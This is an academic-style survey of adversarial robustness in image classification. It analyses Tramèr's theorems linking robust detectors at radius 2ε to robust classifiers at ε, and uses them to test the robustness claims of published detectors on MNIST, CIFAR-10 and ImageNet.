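*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a practical defence against patches, has the same structure. It applies blank masks to the image one at a time, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the network gives the same label under every mask, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. If the minority label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence outputs it. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

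Xiang and colleagues prove that this always gives the right label against one patch if the network correctly labels the clean image under every pair of masks. The same condition also allows a detector for two patches, which rejects any image whose label changes under some pair of masks. If an image contains two patches, one pair of masks hides both, and the network then gives the correct label. So if the patches have changed the label of the unmasked image, the detector rejects it. The detector accepts the clean image if the network also labels it correctly without masks.

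Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that detecting one patch takes one mask at a time, and recovering the correct label takes two. For two patches, detection takes two masks and recovery takes four. Two masks can therefore either detect two patches or recover the label when there is one, just as an error-correcting code that detects two errors can correct one. Zhou and colleagues also face the two-step problem, because they want to guarantee the label of an image that may already contain a patch. They have to consider every further patch an attacker could add, so they consider images with up to two patches.

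The search in PatchCleanser is short because a mask removes a patch whatever the attacker has drawn on it, so the defence only has to try different positions. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to cover any patch of 32 by 32, which is about 2% of the image. In the worst case, the network has to label about 1,300 masked versions. At that patch size, Xiang and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified robust accuracy of 62.1%. PatchCleanser needs a network that still recognises objects when two parts of the picture are missing, so it isn't a fast version of Theorem 4, which works with an arbitrary detector.

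Applying the two-patch result to a published detector requires knowing how it performs against two patches, and many defences are designed for only one. It also requires checking how the designers treat clean images. *CrossCert* (2024) defines certified detection as a guarantee that the defence raises a warning whenever a patch changes the label. A defence that warned on every image would meet this definition, but the constructed classifier would then have no accepted image to copy a label from.

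## From a classifier back to a detector, and what the two results imply

A robust classifier already counts as a detector that is robust at the same radius and never rejects anything. Theorem 5 of Tramèr's paper doubles that radius by adding a rule for rejecting inputs. Suppose that a classifier f_clf has

R_adv(f_clf, ε/2) = β

Then there is an explicit way to build a detector f_det with

R(f_det) ≤ β and R_adv-det(f_det, ε) ≤ β

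The constructed detector receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and does the following:

1. It runs the classifier on x̂ and notes the label.
2. It searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently.
3. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it outputs the label.

Suppose an attacker pushes a photograph of a ship just across the boundary into the region that the classifier labels "truck". The detector rejects the altered image because there are images labelled "ship" within ε/2 of it. To get past the detector, the attacker would have to push the image more than ε/2 beyond the boundary. The boundary is already more than ε/2 from the clean photograph, so the total change would exceed ε.

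For the proof, suppose the classifier gives the correct label y at every point within ε/2 of a clean image x. The detector's search around x then finds no other label, so it accepts x and labels it y. Now let an attacker move x to some x̂ at most ε away, and let x* be the point halfway between them. Since x* is within ε/2 of both points, the classifier labels it y and the detector's search around x̂ covers it. If the classifier gives x̂ a wrong label, the search finds a different label at x* and the detector rejects x̂. If the classifier labels x̂ correctly, the detector either outputs y or rejects, and both count as success.

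We can apply the construction to the three-bit repetition code. Majority voting corrects one flip, so it is a classifier with radius 1. The constructed detector rejects a string if one flip can change its majority. For example, it rejects 001, whose majority is 0, because flipping the second bit gives 011, whose majority is 1. It accepts only the codewords 000 and 111, so it matches the original detector, which catches up to two flips.

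This detector has to search every time, unlike Theorem 4's classifier, which searches only after a rejection. It can accept an image only after checking every image within ε/2 of it. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector radius of 8/255, this again means checking up to about 10^2931 images.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The constructed detector labels a clean image correctly exactly when the classifier is correct at every point within ε/2 of it. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy, and so does its robust accuracy with detection.

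For example, the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers whose results Bunzel collected correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under attack at 8/255. The detector built from it would have a radius of 16/255 but correctly label at most 75.28% of clean images. It would reject about 18% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, because each has a nearby image that the classifier labels differently.

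Theorem 4 has no such drawback, but converting a detector into a classifier and back can lose accuracy. In the earlier example of five images, the constructed classifier may label a point near the frog "bird". A detector built from that classifier would then reject the clean frog image, which the original detector accepted.

No construction can avoid this loss in every case. Suppose 90% of inputs are the number 0, with label A, and 10% are the number 1, with label B. A classifier that outputs B above 0.9 and A otherwise makes no errors on clean inputs. At radius 0.5 it is robust on 0 but not on 1, so its robust error is 10%. A detector with a robust error of at most 10% at radius 1 must be robust on 0. An attacker can turn 0 into 1, so the detector can't output B on 1. Its clean error is therefore at least 10%.

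### Metrics without midpoints

Tramèr states Theorem 5 for an arbitrary metric but asserts without proof that x* exists, and in some metric spaces it doesn't. The theorem is false, for example, in a space with only two points, 0 and 1, at distance 1, with labels A and B, when ε = 1. No other point lies within 0.5 of either, so a classifier that labels both correctly has zero robust error at ε/2. At radius 1, however, an attacker can turn either point into the other. A detector that correctly labels 1 as B therefore fails on 0, so no detector succeeds on both.

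The repetition code gives a less artificial example. Under Hamming distance, an attacker with radius 1.5 can still flip only one bit, so majority voting is robust at 1.5. Theorem 5 would then imply that a detector with radius 3 exists, but none can, because three flips turn 000 into the other codeword, 111.

The missing condition is the midpoint property, which requires a point halfway between any two points. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, use it in their analysis of the contest between attacker and classifier. Spaces in which a norm measures distance have this property because the average of two points lies halfway between them. These include lists of real numbers under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that most of the spaces and distances used in machine learning have the property. The error in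 the theorem's wording therefore does not affect the usual results on images.

Theorem 5 requires only that any two points at most ε apart have some point within ε/2 of both. Images stored as whole numbers satisfy this for an ℓ∞ radius of eight steps, since a change of up to eight splits into two changes of up to four. They don't satisfy it for a radius of one step, because a radius of half a step allows no change. When distance is the number of patches, the condition holds for two patches, since restoring the pixels under one of them gives the intermediate image. A classifier robust to one patch can therefore be turned into a detector robust to two.

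### Certificates in place of the search

A certified classifier comes with a procedure that tries to prove that the label stays the same everywhere within a given radius of an input. The detector can use this procedure instead of the exhaustive search, accepting an input if the proof succeeds and rejecting it if the proof fails. If a differently labelled point exists within that radius, no valid proof is possible, so the detector never accepts an input that the exhaustive search would reject. But a proof attempt can also fail when there is no such point, so this faster detector rejects more inputs than the one that uses exhaustive search.

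Tramèr finds this idea already implicit in Wong and Kolter's (2017) *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their method detects every adversarial example within the radius but may also flag some clean images.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to get such proofs. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the radius can change the label.

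The ranges are often too wide because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. But computing the bounds takes little more than two runs of the network, according to Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Tighter methods such as β-CROWN split the problem into cases according to which units are active. If N units could be either active or inactive, there can be 2^N cases, so β-CROWN is too slow for large-scale training, though researchers can use it to check a finished network.

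Zhang and colleagues want a detector that rejects every change of label within ε, even when the attacker starts from a clean image that the detector would itself reject, so it must check the full radius ε. In Theorem 5, rejected clean images already count as errors, so checking a radius of ε/2 is enough for the remaining images. On SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, they found that rejecting every image with a certified ℓ2 radius below 1.0 rejects all clean images. A threshold of 0.5 rejects 86% of them, and by the midpoint argument the rest are still safe against changes of up to 1.0.

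Zhang and colleagues report lower false alarm rates on SortNet for their own fully certified rule than for the other rule, for example 58.5% instead of 86% at 0.5. But by their formulas the two rules are the same test, so the gap probably comes from how they computed each one.

### Certified results on CIFAR-10

Theorem 5 predicts that certified detectors should do at least as well at a given radius as certified classifiers do at half that radius. Tramèr compared this prediction with two published defences. The classifier uses CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. The detector is from *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021). They gave a network an extra output class for rejection and trained it so that, for every perturbation within the radius, either the correct class or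 the rejection class outscores every wrong class.

In the first pair, the classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the detector reaches 37% at 8/255. In the second, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes the close match as support for the view that classification is about twice as hard as detection with current techniques, measured by the radius covered.

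The table adds results at equal radii and a newer detector by Baharlouei and colleagues. It uses the original figure of 36.4%, which Tramèr gives as 37%.

| Defence | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (classifier) | 39% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues (detector) | – | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| Baharlouei and colleagues (detector), interval bounds | – | 38.6% | 35.4% |
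| Baharlouei and colleagues (detector), β-CROWN | – | 42.5% | 37.2% |

At equal radii, the 2021 detector is ahead of the classifier by 3 points at 8/255 and by 9 points at 16/255, so the option to reject clearly helps.

Tramèr calls the 39% detector implied by Theorem 5 inefficient, and counts speed as an advantage of the 2021 detector. But the 39% is a certified figure, so CROWN-IBP's certificates can replace the search. The resulting detector is fast. It accepts an image only if its label is certified at 4/255, and its certified robust accuracy with detection is 39% at 8/255. The purpose-built 2021 detector scores slightly lower on this measure, but it correctly labels 44.4% of clean images instead of 39%.

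The match is weak evidence about how hard the two tasks are, as Tramèr acknowledges. Certified figures depend on the quality of the proofs as well as the robustness of the network. At 4/255, the best adversarially trained classifier at the time reached about 79% against attacks, roughly twice the certified 39%. With unlimited time, one could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the radius. A certified detector with 60% at 8/255 would therefore imply only a slow classifier with 60% at 4/255, which would not be surprising. Both defences also rely on interval bounds, so their figures could be close because of a shared limitation of that technique.

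Baharlouei and colleagues improved on the 2021 detector by using several rejection classes instead of one. In their example, real data cluster around 0 and attacks cluster around −10 and 10. A linear model with one rejection class can reject attacks on only one side and makes errors on about 34% of inputs, while adding a second rejection class lowers the error rate to below 10%. In training, the extra classes tended to become copies of each other, so the team added a penalty for classes that the network hardly used.

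The resulting 42.5% and 37.2% appear to beat the 39% and 33% that Theorem 5 derives from CROWN-IBP. Part of the gain comes from better proofs, since switching from interval bounds to β-CROWN adds almost 4 points at 8/255 on the same network. The scoring also differs from Tramèr's. At 16/255, the detector correctly labels only 33.8% of clean images, less than its certified figure of 37.2%. Tramèr's definition counts every rejected clean image as a failure, so the certified figure could not exceed 33.8%, which is close to the 33% derived from CROWN-IBP.

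The figure at 8/255 may be too high for the same reason. In a separate test at that radius, an attack on a network with almost the same clean accuracy succeeded on 60.3% of images, so that network can be robust on at most 39.7%. Baharlouei and colleagues describe the 2021 detector's certification test in the same terms as their own, so its figures may also be somewhat too high.

### Which impossibility results carry over

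The two theorems show that, in any space with midpoints and with unlimited computation, the lowest robust error classifiers can reach at radius ε equals the lowest detectors can reach at 2ε. Theorem 4 turns any detector at 2ε into a classifier at ε that is at least as good, and Theorem 5 does the reverse. A lower bound on the robust error of classifiers at ε therefore also applies to detectors at 2ε, provided the bound holds no matter how much computation the classifier uses.

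The radius needs care. Suppose someone has proved that every classifier with a clean error of at most α has a robust error of at least β at radius ε. If a detector had a clean error of at most α and a robust error below β at radius 2ε, Theorem 4 would turn it into a classifier that contradicts the proof. So every detector with R(f_det) ≤ α has

R_adv-det(f_det, 2ε) ≥ β

Tramèr's text has ε/2 here instead of 2ε. That version is false, and it would be a much stronger claim because it would limit detectors even against perturbations a quarter as large. The two-number task used earlier to explain why Theorem 4 halves the radius is a counterexample. If its clean inputs, 0 and 1, are equally likely, every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at radius 0.5, but the detector that accepts only these two numbers makes no errors at radius 0.25. At radius 1, twice the classifier's radius, every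 detector does have a robust error of at least 50%.

One result that carries over is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes. The same limit applies to detectors at twice the radius. This relies on Theorem 4 preserving clean accuracy; otherwise, the constructed classifier might not be accurate enough for the original proof to cover it. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a trade-off directly for two-class problems with an option to reject. It holds whatever method decides which inputs to reject, although the paper uses its own measures of performance and robustness.

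Limits on training data for robust classification also apply to detection. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for an artificial task with normally distributed inputs, robust classification takes more training examples than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. Theorem 4 needs no additional data, so a training set too small to learn a robust classifier at ε is also too small to learn an equally good detector at 2ε.

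Other limits come from images of different classes that lie close together. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) bases its bounds on pairs of inputs that an attacker can make indistinguishable. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with radius ε can turn both into the image halfway between them, so any classifier fails on at least one. An attacker with radius 2ε can turn the cat image into the dog image, so any detector also fails on at least one.

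Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and that 300 cats can each be paired with a different dog within 2ε. At least 300 of the 2,000 images must then fail, which is a robust error of 15% for any classifier at ε or any detector at 2ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the exact optimum for two equally common classes:

lowest robust error = ½ × (1 − D_ε)

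D_ε is the share of each class left without a partner within 2ε under the best possible pairing. If the best pairing in the example has 300 pairs, D_ε is 0.7 and the formula gives 15%. If every image has a partner, no classifier can do better than guessing.

Tramèr also lists a trade-off between robustness to different types of change, which he and Boneh proved in 2019. Doubling the radius is not enough here, because when an attacker may use either of two types of change, the constructed classifier has no information about which one to undo, and its search may add a change of one type to an attack of the other. The detector must therefore also withstand one change of each type in combination, and the transferred limit applies only to attackers who can combine them.

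Computational hardness results for robust classification do not carry over to detection. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) described artificial tasks for which no efficient method can learn a robust classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast, robust detector for such a task would not contradict them, because the classifier constructed from it in Theorem 4 would be slow, and their results allow slow robust classifiers.

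## What fourteen published detectors were implicitly claiming

Theorem 4 converts a claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier at half the radius, a kind of claim specialists know how to judge. Tramèr did this conversion for fourteen published detectors. For twelve of them, the reported results imply that there is a slow classifier more robust than the best ones he could compare it with.

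Earlier sections described six of the fourteen detectors: those by Feinman and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. The other eight are by Grosse and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Ma and Liu, Raghuram and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues. Tramèr chose detectors whose published figures were easy to convert, not a random sample, so twelve out of fourteen is not an estimate of the share of all detectors that have inflated results.

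### From reported error rates to an implied classifier

Some of the papers report a robust error close to Tramèr's definition. Others report three separate rates, which he adds up:

R_adv-det(f_det, ε) ≤ FPR + FNR + R

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of clean images that the detector rejects; FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacked images that it misses; and R is the share of clean images that the underlying network mislabels. A detector can fail on an image only by rejecting the clean version, mislabelling the clean version, or accepting and mislabelling an altered one, so the total failure rate is at most FPR + FNR + R. Subtracting this sum from 100% gives the lowest robust accuracy with detection that fits the published figures.

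The sum counts some images twice, for example when the network mislabels a clean image that the detector also rejects, so the designers may have implied an even higher robust accuracy than the formula gives. But the reported FNR covers only the attacks that the designers tried, and the worst-case FNR may be much higher. The formula therefore converts the designers' reported results without measuring how robust their detector is.

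Tramèr left out papers that report only a ROC-AUC score, because very different detectors can have the same ROC-AUC. Suppose 5% of attacked images look less suspicious than every clean image, and the other 95% look more suspicious than every clean image. The ROC-AUC is then 95%, and a well-placed threshold misses 5% of attacks without rejecting any clean images. Now suppose the detector's scores for clean and attacked images follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With a ROC-AUC of 95%, the best threshold misses about 12% of attacks and rejects about 12% of clean images. The sum of the two error rates is 5% in the first case and 24% in the second.

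The last step is to halve the radius and find the best known classifier at that smaller radius. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr used an adversarially trained network that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021. The comparison is fair because they trained it without outside data, and Theorem 4's classifier needs no more data than the detector. For ImageNet, he used networks that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019, and for MNIST, he used two other adversarially trained networks.

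He attacked each network himself at the halved radius, usually with a single strong attack. A fuller set of attacks would have lowered the classifiers' scores and widened the gaps, though probably not by much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a shortened standard test that uses three of the four attacks and a quarter of the images, and gives scores only about 0.5 points higher than the full test.

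### The sixteen comparisons

The table lists two of the detectors on two datasets each, so it has sixteen comparisons. The published results imply the robust accuracy with detection shown in the fourth column. By Theorem 4, the constructed classifier has the same robust accuracy at half the radius.

| Dataset | Detector | Claimed radius | Implied accuracy, at least | Halved radius | Best classifier there |
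|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 0.25 | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues | ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 2.1 | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2 8.9 | 74% | 4.45 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
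| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 0.5 | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68% | 1/255 | 55% |
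| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 1/255 | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 7% | 13/255 | 5% |

Only the detectors from Roth and colleagues and from Jha and colleagues stay below the best classifier. In half of the rows, which cover seven of the fourteen detectors, the detector is ahead by more than 20 points.

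Miller and colleagues' results imply a robust accuracy with detection of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values of an image by about 13 steps each. If the detector worked as reported, Theorem 4 would turn it into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at half that radius, 1.45. Rebuffi and colleagues' network, the best classifier in use, reached 30% at 1.45.

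Raghuram and colleagues reported separate error rates. On CIFAR-10, their network mislabelled 5% of clean images. At a threshold that rejected up to 20% of clean images, the detector missed up to 19% of attacks within an ℓ2 radius of 4.0. The formula gives

100% − 5% − 19% − 20% = 56%

The constructed classifier would therefore reach at least 56% at a radius of 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Unlike most of the other teams, Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks. Tramèr concludes that these attacks were probably too weak and that a stronger attack would break the detector.

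### A radius larger than the distance between digits

Raghuram and colleagues reported that, on MNIST, their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks within an ℓ2 radius of 8.9 while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so a change of 8.9 can turn 79 of them from black to white. Tramèr points out that a typical MNIST image has a picture of some other digit much closer to it than that.

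An attacker with this radius can usually replace a picture of a 3 with a genuine picture of another digit, such as an 8. The new picture is a clean image, and the network will label it "8". Since the detector accepts at least 80% of clean images, this substitution should succeed on roughly 80% of the images that have a genuine picture of a different digit within the radius. The attack that Raghuram and colleagues used succeeded on no more than 5%, so it was far from the worst case.

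The same problem appears at the halved radius of 4.45, where the best classifier scored 0%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses ℓ2 changes of 4 on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10 to produce visibly different pictures, and describes changes of this size as large enough to alter an image's true class. No method can be robust to them, however much data or time it has. The distances between digits already rule out this row's claim, so comparing it with the best known classifier is hardly necessary.

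### A breakthrough or an error

When a detector's reported robustness implies a classifier far more robust than the best known one, Tramèr argues that either its designers have made a major advance in robust classification without noticing, or the detector is less robust than they reported. The theorem is consistent with both explanations, but he considers the second much more likely.

One reason is that years of work on robust classifiers have brought only slow progress. The constructed classifier is slow to run, but nobody had found a way to use extra running time to make classifiers more robust without more data. Many of the detectors are also simple and apply a standard statistical test to a network's features. Equally simple ideas, such as removing noise from the image or compressing it, had failed to make classifiers robust.

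None of the papers mentioned that its results implied a much better classifier. In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that a proof may be mistaken if its method seems to yield "something much stronger and maybe even false" and its authors never discuss this. Tramèr compares the detector papers' omission to this warning sign. He proposes that designers who believe their detection results should openly claim a breakthrough in classification, so that other researchers check it as carefully as any other breakthrough.

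A more charitable reading is that the measurements are right but do not describe the worst case, so Theorem 4 does not apply. Tramèr acknowledges in a footnote that he treats results on fixed attacks as approximations of the worst case because, he says, the designers concluded that their detectors were robust to all attacks. If a designer drew no such conclusion, the comparison shows only that the tests cannot support it.

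The size of the gap also matters, because it may be possible to build a better classifier than the best one known. Yu and colleagues' 7% against 5% could reflect ordinary progress, and the ImageNet classifiers in the comparison were already three years old. Grosse and colleagues' lead of 4 points also looks small, although it would cut the robust error from 6% to 2%. Nor does a small gap show that a detector works. Feinman and colleagues were only 7 points ahead, but Carlini and Wagner had evaded the Feinman detector on CIFAR-10 with changes averaging 1.1, well within the claimed radius of 2.7.

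Later attacks are consistent with Tramèr's suspicions, but most are weak evidence for his method. Researchers had already evaded the detectors of Feinman, Xu, Li, and Hendrycks and Gimpel, and had reduced the robustness of Yin's. Since nearly every detector of that period failed, a test that flagged twelve of the fourteen at random would also have looked accurate.

A 2026 result is more informative because it concerns a detector that the re-evaluations in earlier sections did not cover. Lee and colleagues' detector measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of its class, adjusted for how much those features vary. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked a simplified version that ignores correlations between features. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every attack that fooled the network also got past this version of the detector. Lee and colleagues' results had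 implied a robust accuracy with detection of 81% at 20/255, a radius two and a half times as large.

### Detectors that stay below the best classifier

Roth and colleagues' result depends on which of their tests one uses. For their main test at 8/255, the formula gives 100% − 0.2% − 0.9% − 3.8% = 95.1%, which is 16 points above the best classifier at 4/255. The lower detection rate in their adaptive test reduces the figure to 67.4%. Tramèr's 66% is close to this, so he probably used the adaptive result.

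Even this more modest claim was wrong. The 2020 re-evaluation brought the detector's robust accuracy close to zero. The comparison with classifiers can't reveal this kind of error, because 66% at 8/255 would have been an unremarkable result. It can only identify claims that are too good, not broken detectors with moderate reported scores.

The results of Jha and colleagues imply only 30% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, below the 55% that the best classifier reached at half that radius. Such a low figure is believable, but it gives little reason to use the detector.

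Any robust classifier is also a detector at the same radius, so a useful detector should do better than the best classifier at its own radius ε. If it also does much better than the best classifier at ε/2, its designers have implicitly claimed a breakthrough. Results that are both credible and useful therefore lie mostly between the best classifiers' performance at ε and at ε/2.

### The same claims against the classifiers of 2026

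Classifiers have improved considerably since these comparisons began. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best RobustBench result that Bunzel collected is 75.28%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a classifier that uses no adversarial training and is randomised when it runs. The previous best for a randomised classifier was 71.29%. Attacks on randomised classifiers have to average over many runs, 20 in this case, and Tramèr warns that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

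The leaderboard measures CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. None of the halved radii in Tramèr's comparison matches either of these, but some rows can still be updated because a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

- Lee and colleagues' results imply 81% at 10/255. A classifier with 76.63% at 8/255 can't exceed that figure at a larger radius, so the implied classifier would still be a record.
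- The same argument applies to Li and colleagues, whose results imply 80% at 13/255. Here the gap is probably much wider, since robust accuracy usually drops steeply between 8/255 and 13/255. In Tramèr's tests of Rebuffi and colleagues' network, it fell from 59% at 10/255 to 44% at 13/255.
- Ma and Liu's results imply 96% at 2/255. Bunzel's leading network labels only 93.6% of clean images correctly, so it can't reach 96% at any radius. A classifier trained for very small changes might come closer, because training for a smaller radius usually costs less clean accuracy. This claim is therefore harder to dismiss than the other two.
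- Roth and colleagues' 66% at 4/255 remains below the best classifier, which was already at 79% in 2021.

The leaderboard can't be used to check the ℓ2 rows, because even the smallest halved radius on CIFAR-10, 0.85, is too large. But one of Tramèr's baselines was too low when he published it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the labels. The size of the majority can be used to prove, with a small probability of error, that no change within some radius will alter the outcome. The paper's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10 is about 18%, whereas Tramèr used 10%. The higher baseline reduces the gap to Raghuram and colleagues' implied 56% from 46 points to about 38, which is still very large.

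Newer classifiers often use additional training data, and Bunzel's source records which ones do. A strict comparison would exclude those classifiers, which would either leave the gaps unchanged or widen them.

### Newer detectors

In 2022 Tramèr asked detector designers to directly report robust accuracy with detection. Recent papers still tend to report results on clean and attacked images separately, so anyone comparing their detectors with classifiers has to check the radius, the attack and the definition of success.

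In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They found that an attack's effect often grows abruptly between a few consecutive layers, while harmless changes to an image grow more evenly. The detector's first check tries to reconstruct earlier layers' features from the last layer's, and counts large errors concentrated in a few layers as evidence of an attack. Its second check slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the network's output with the change in its features. The detector learns from clean images only.

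They tested it at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.49%, using a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean images. Against PGD, a standard multi-step attack, the detector caught 99.27% of altered images. The formula gives

100% − 5% − 0.73% − 7.51% = 86.8%

This would imply a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% that Tramèr found for that perturbation size. The detector caught 88.86% of the adversarial examples from AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses, and the formula then gives a robust accuracy of about 76%. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

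Yun and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that tries to fool the network and lower the detector's score at the same time. Under this attack, the combined system correctly labelled or rejected only 20.72% of the images that the network had labelled correctly beforehand, which lowers the formula's result to about 8%. The same detector, with the same network and radius, can therefore look like a breakthrough, an ordinary result or a failure depending on the attack.

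The choice of threshold can also make the score misleading. If the detector rejects half of all clean images, the system's score in this adaptive test rises to between 68.5% and 74.8%. But the system then labels only 48.7% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy with detection can't be higher than that.

The most prominent figure for the detector is 83.08% in an adaptive test, for a combination with an adversarially trained network. That network has a robust accuracy of 55.88% on its own. The 83.08% is the share of attacked images that the system either labels correctly or rejects, and it leaves out errors on clean images. Suppose the network's clean accuracy equals the 87.49% average for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, and that the detector rejects 5% of clean images. The formula then gives

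100% − 5% − 16.92% − 12.51% ≈ 66%

In another adaptive test at 8/255, the same kind of combination reached 93.32% on images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Under the same assumptions, the formula gives about 76%. Neither result implies a classifier better than the 79% already achieved at 4/255, though the second would if the network's clean accuracy were above about 91%. At 76%, the combination would be roughly as robust as the best ordinary classifiers at 8/255.

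The score of BEYOND, a 2024 detector by He and colleagues, depends heavily on the radius. BEYOND uses a large additional network to compare an image with transformed copies of itself. In an adaptive test reported by Yun and colleagues, the system scored 88.38% at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and 13.80% at 8/255. A reader who saw the first figure without its radius would think the defence was very strong.

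Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses a second network, called a verifier, to check the first network's label. During training, they generate attacks that fool the first network and also challenge the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first network mislabelled 7.02% of clean images, the detector rejected 5.55% of clean images, and 57.23% of successful adaptive attacks got past it. The formula gives

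100% − 7.02% − 5.55% − 57.23% = 30.2%

This is far below the best classifier's result at 4/255, so the claim is believable. It is also far below the 75.28% that the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's collection reaches at 8/255 without rejecting anything. The true figure may be lower, because each attack aimed at one preassigned wrong label, while a real attacker could try all nine. In a separate comparison, training the verifier without these attacks raised the share of attacks that got past it from 53.8% to 99.8%. So the detector's robustness comes almost entirely from a form of adversarial training, the same technique that produces robust classifiers.

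For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared their ℓ2 detector with A²D, which measures how much an image must change before its label does. An image that an attacker has only just pushed across a boundary usually needs a smaller change than a clean one. At a radius of 1.0 on a pretrained vision transformer, A²D caught 93.1% of attacked images and rejected 11.2% of clean ones, while the ℓ2 detector caught 99.3% and rejected 26.6%. If the transformer labels 81% of clean images correctly, which is typical for this model, the formula gives 63% for A²D and 54% for the ℓ2 detector. Tramèr's figure for the best classifier at a radius of 0.5 is also 54%.

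| Detector | Dataset and radius | Attack | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | fixed (PGD) | 87% | at least 79% |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | fixed (AutoAttack) | 76% | at least 79% |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | adaptive | 8% | at least 79% |
| Yun and colleagues, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | adaptive | 66% to 76% | at least 79% |
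| BEYOND | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.01 | adaptive | 76% | at least 85% |
| BEYOND | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | adaptive | 1% | at least 79% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | adaptive | 30% | at least 79% |
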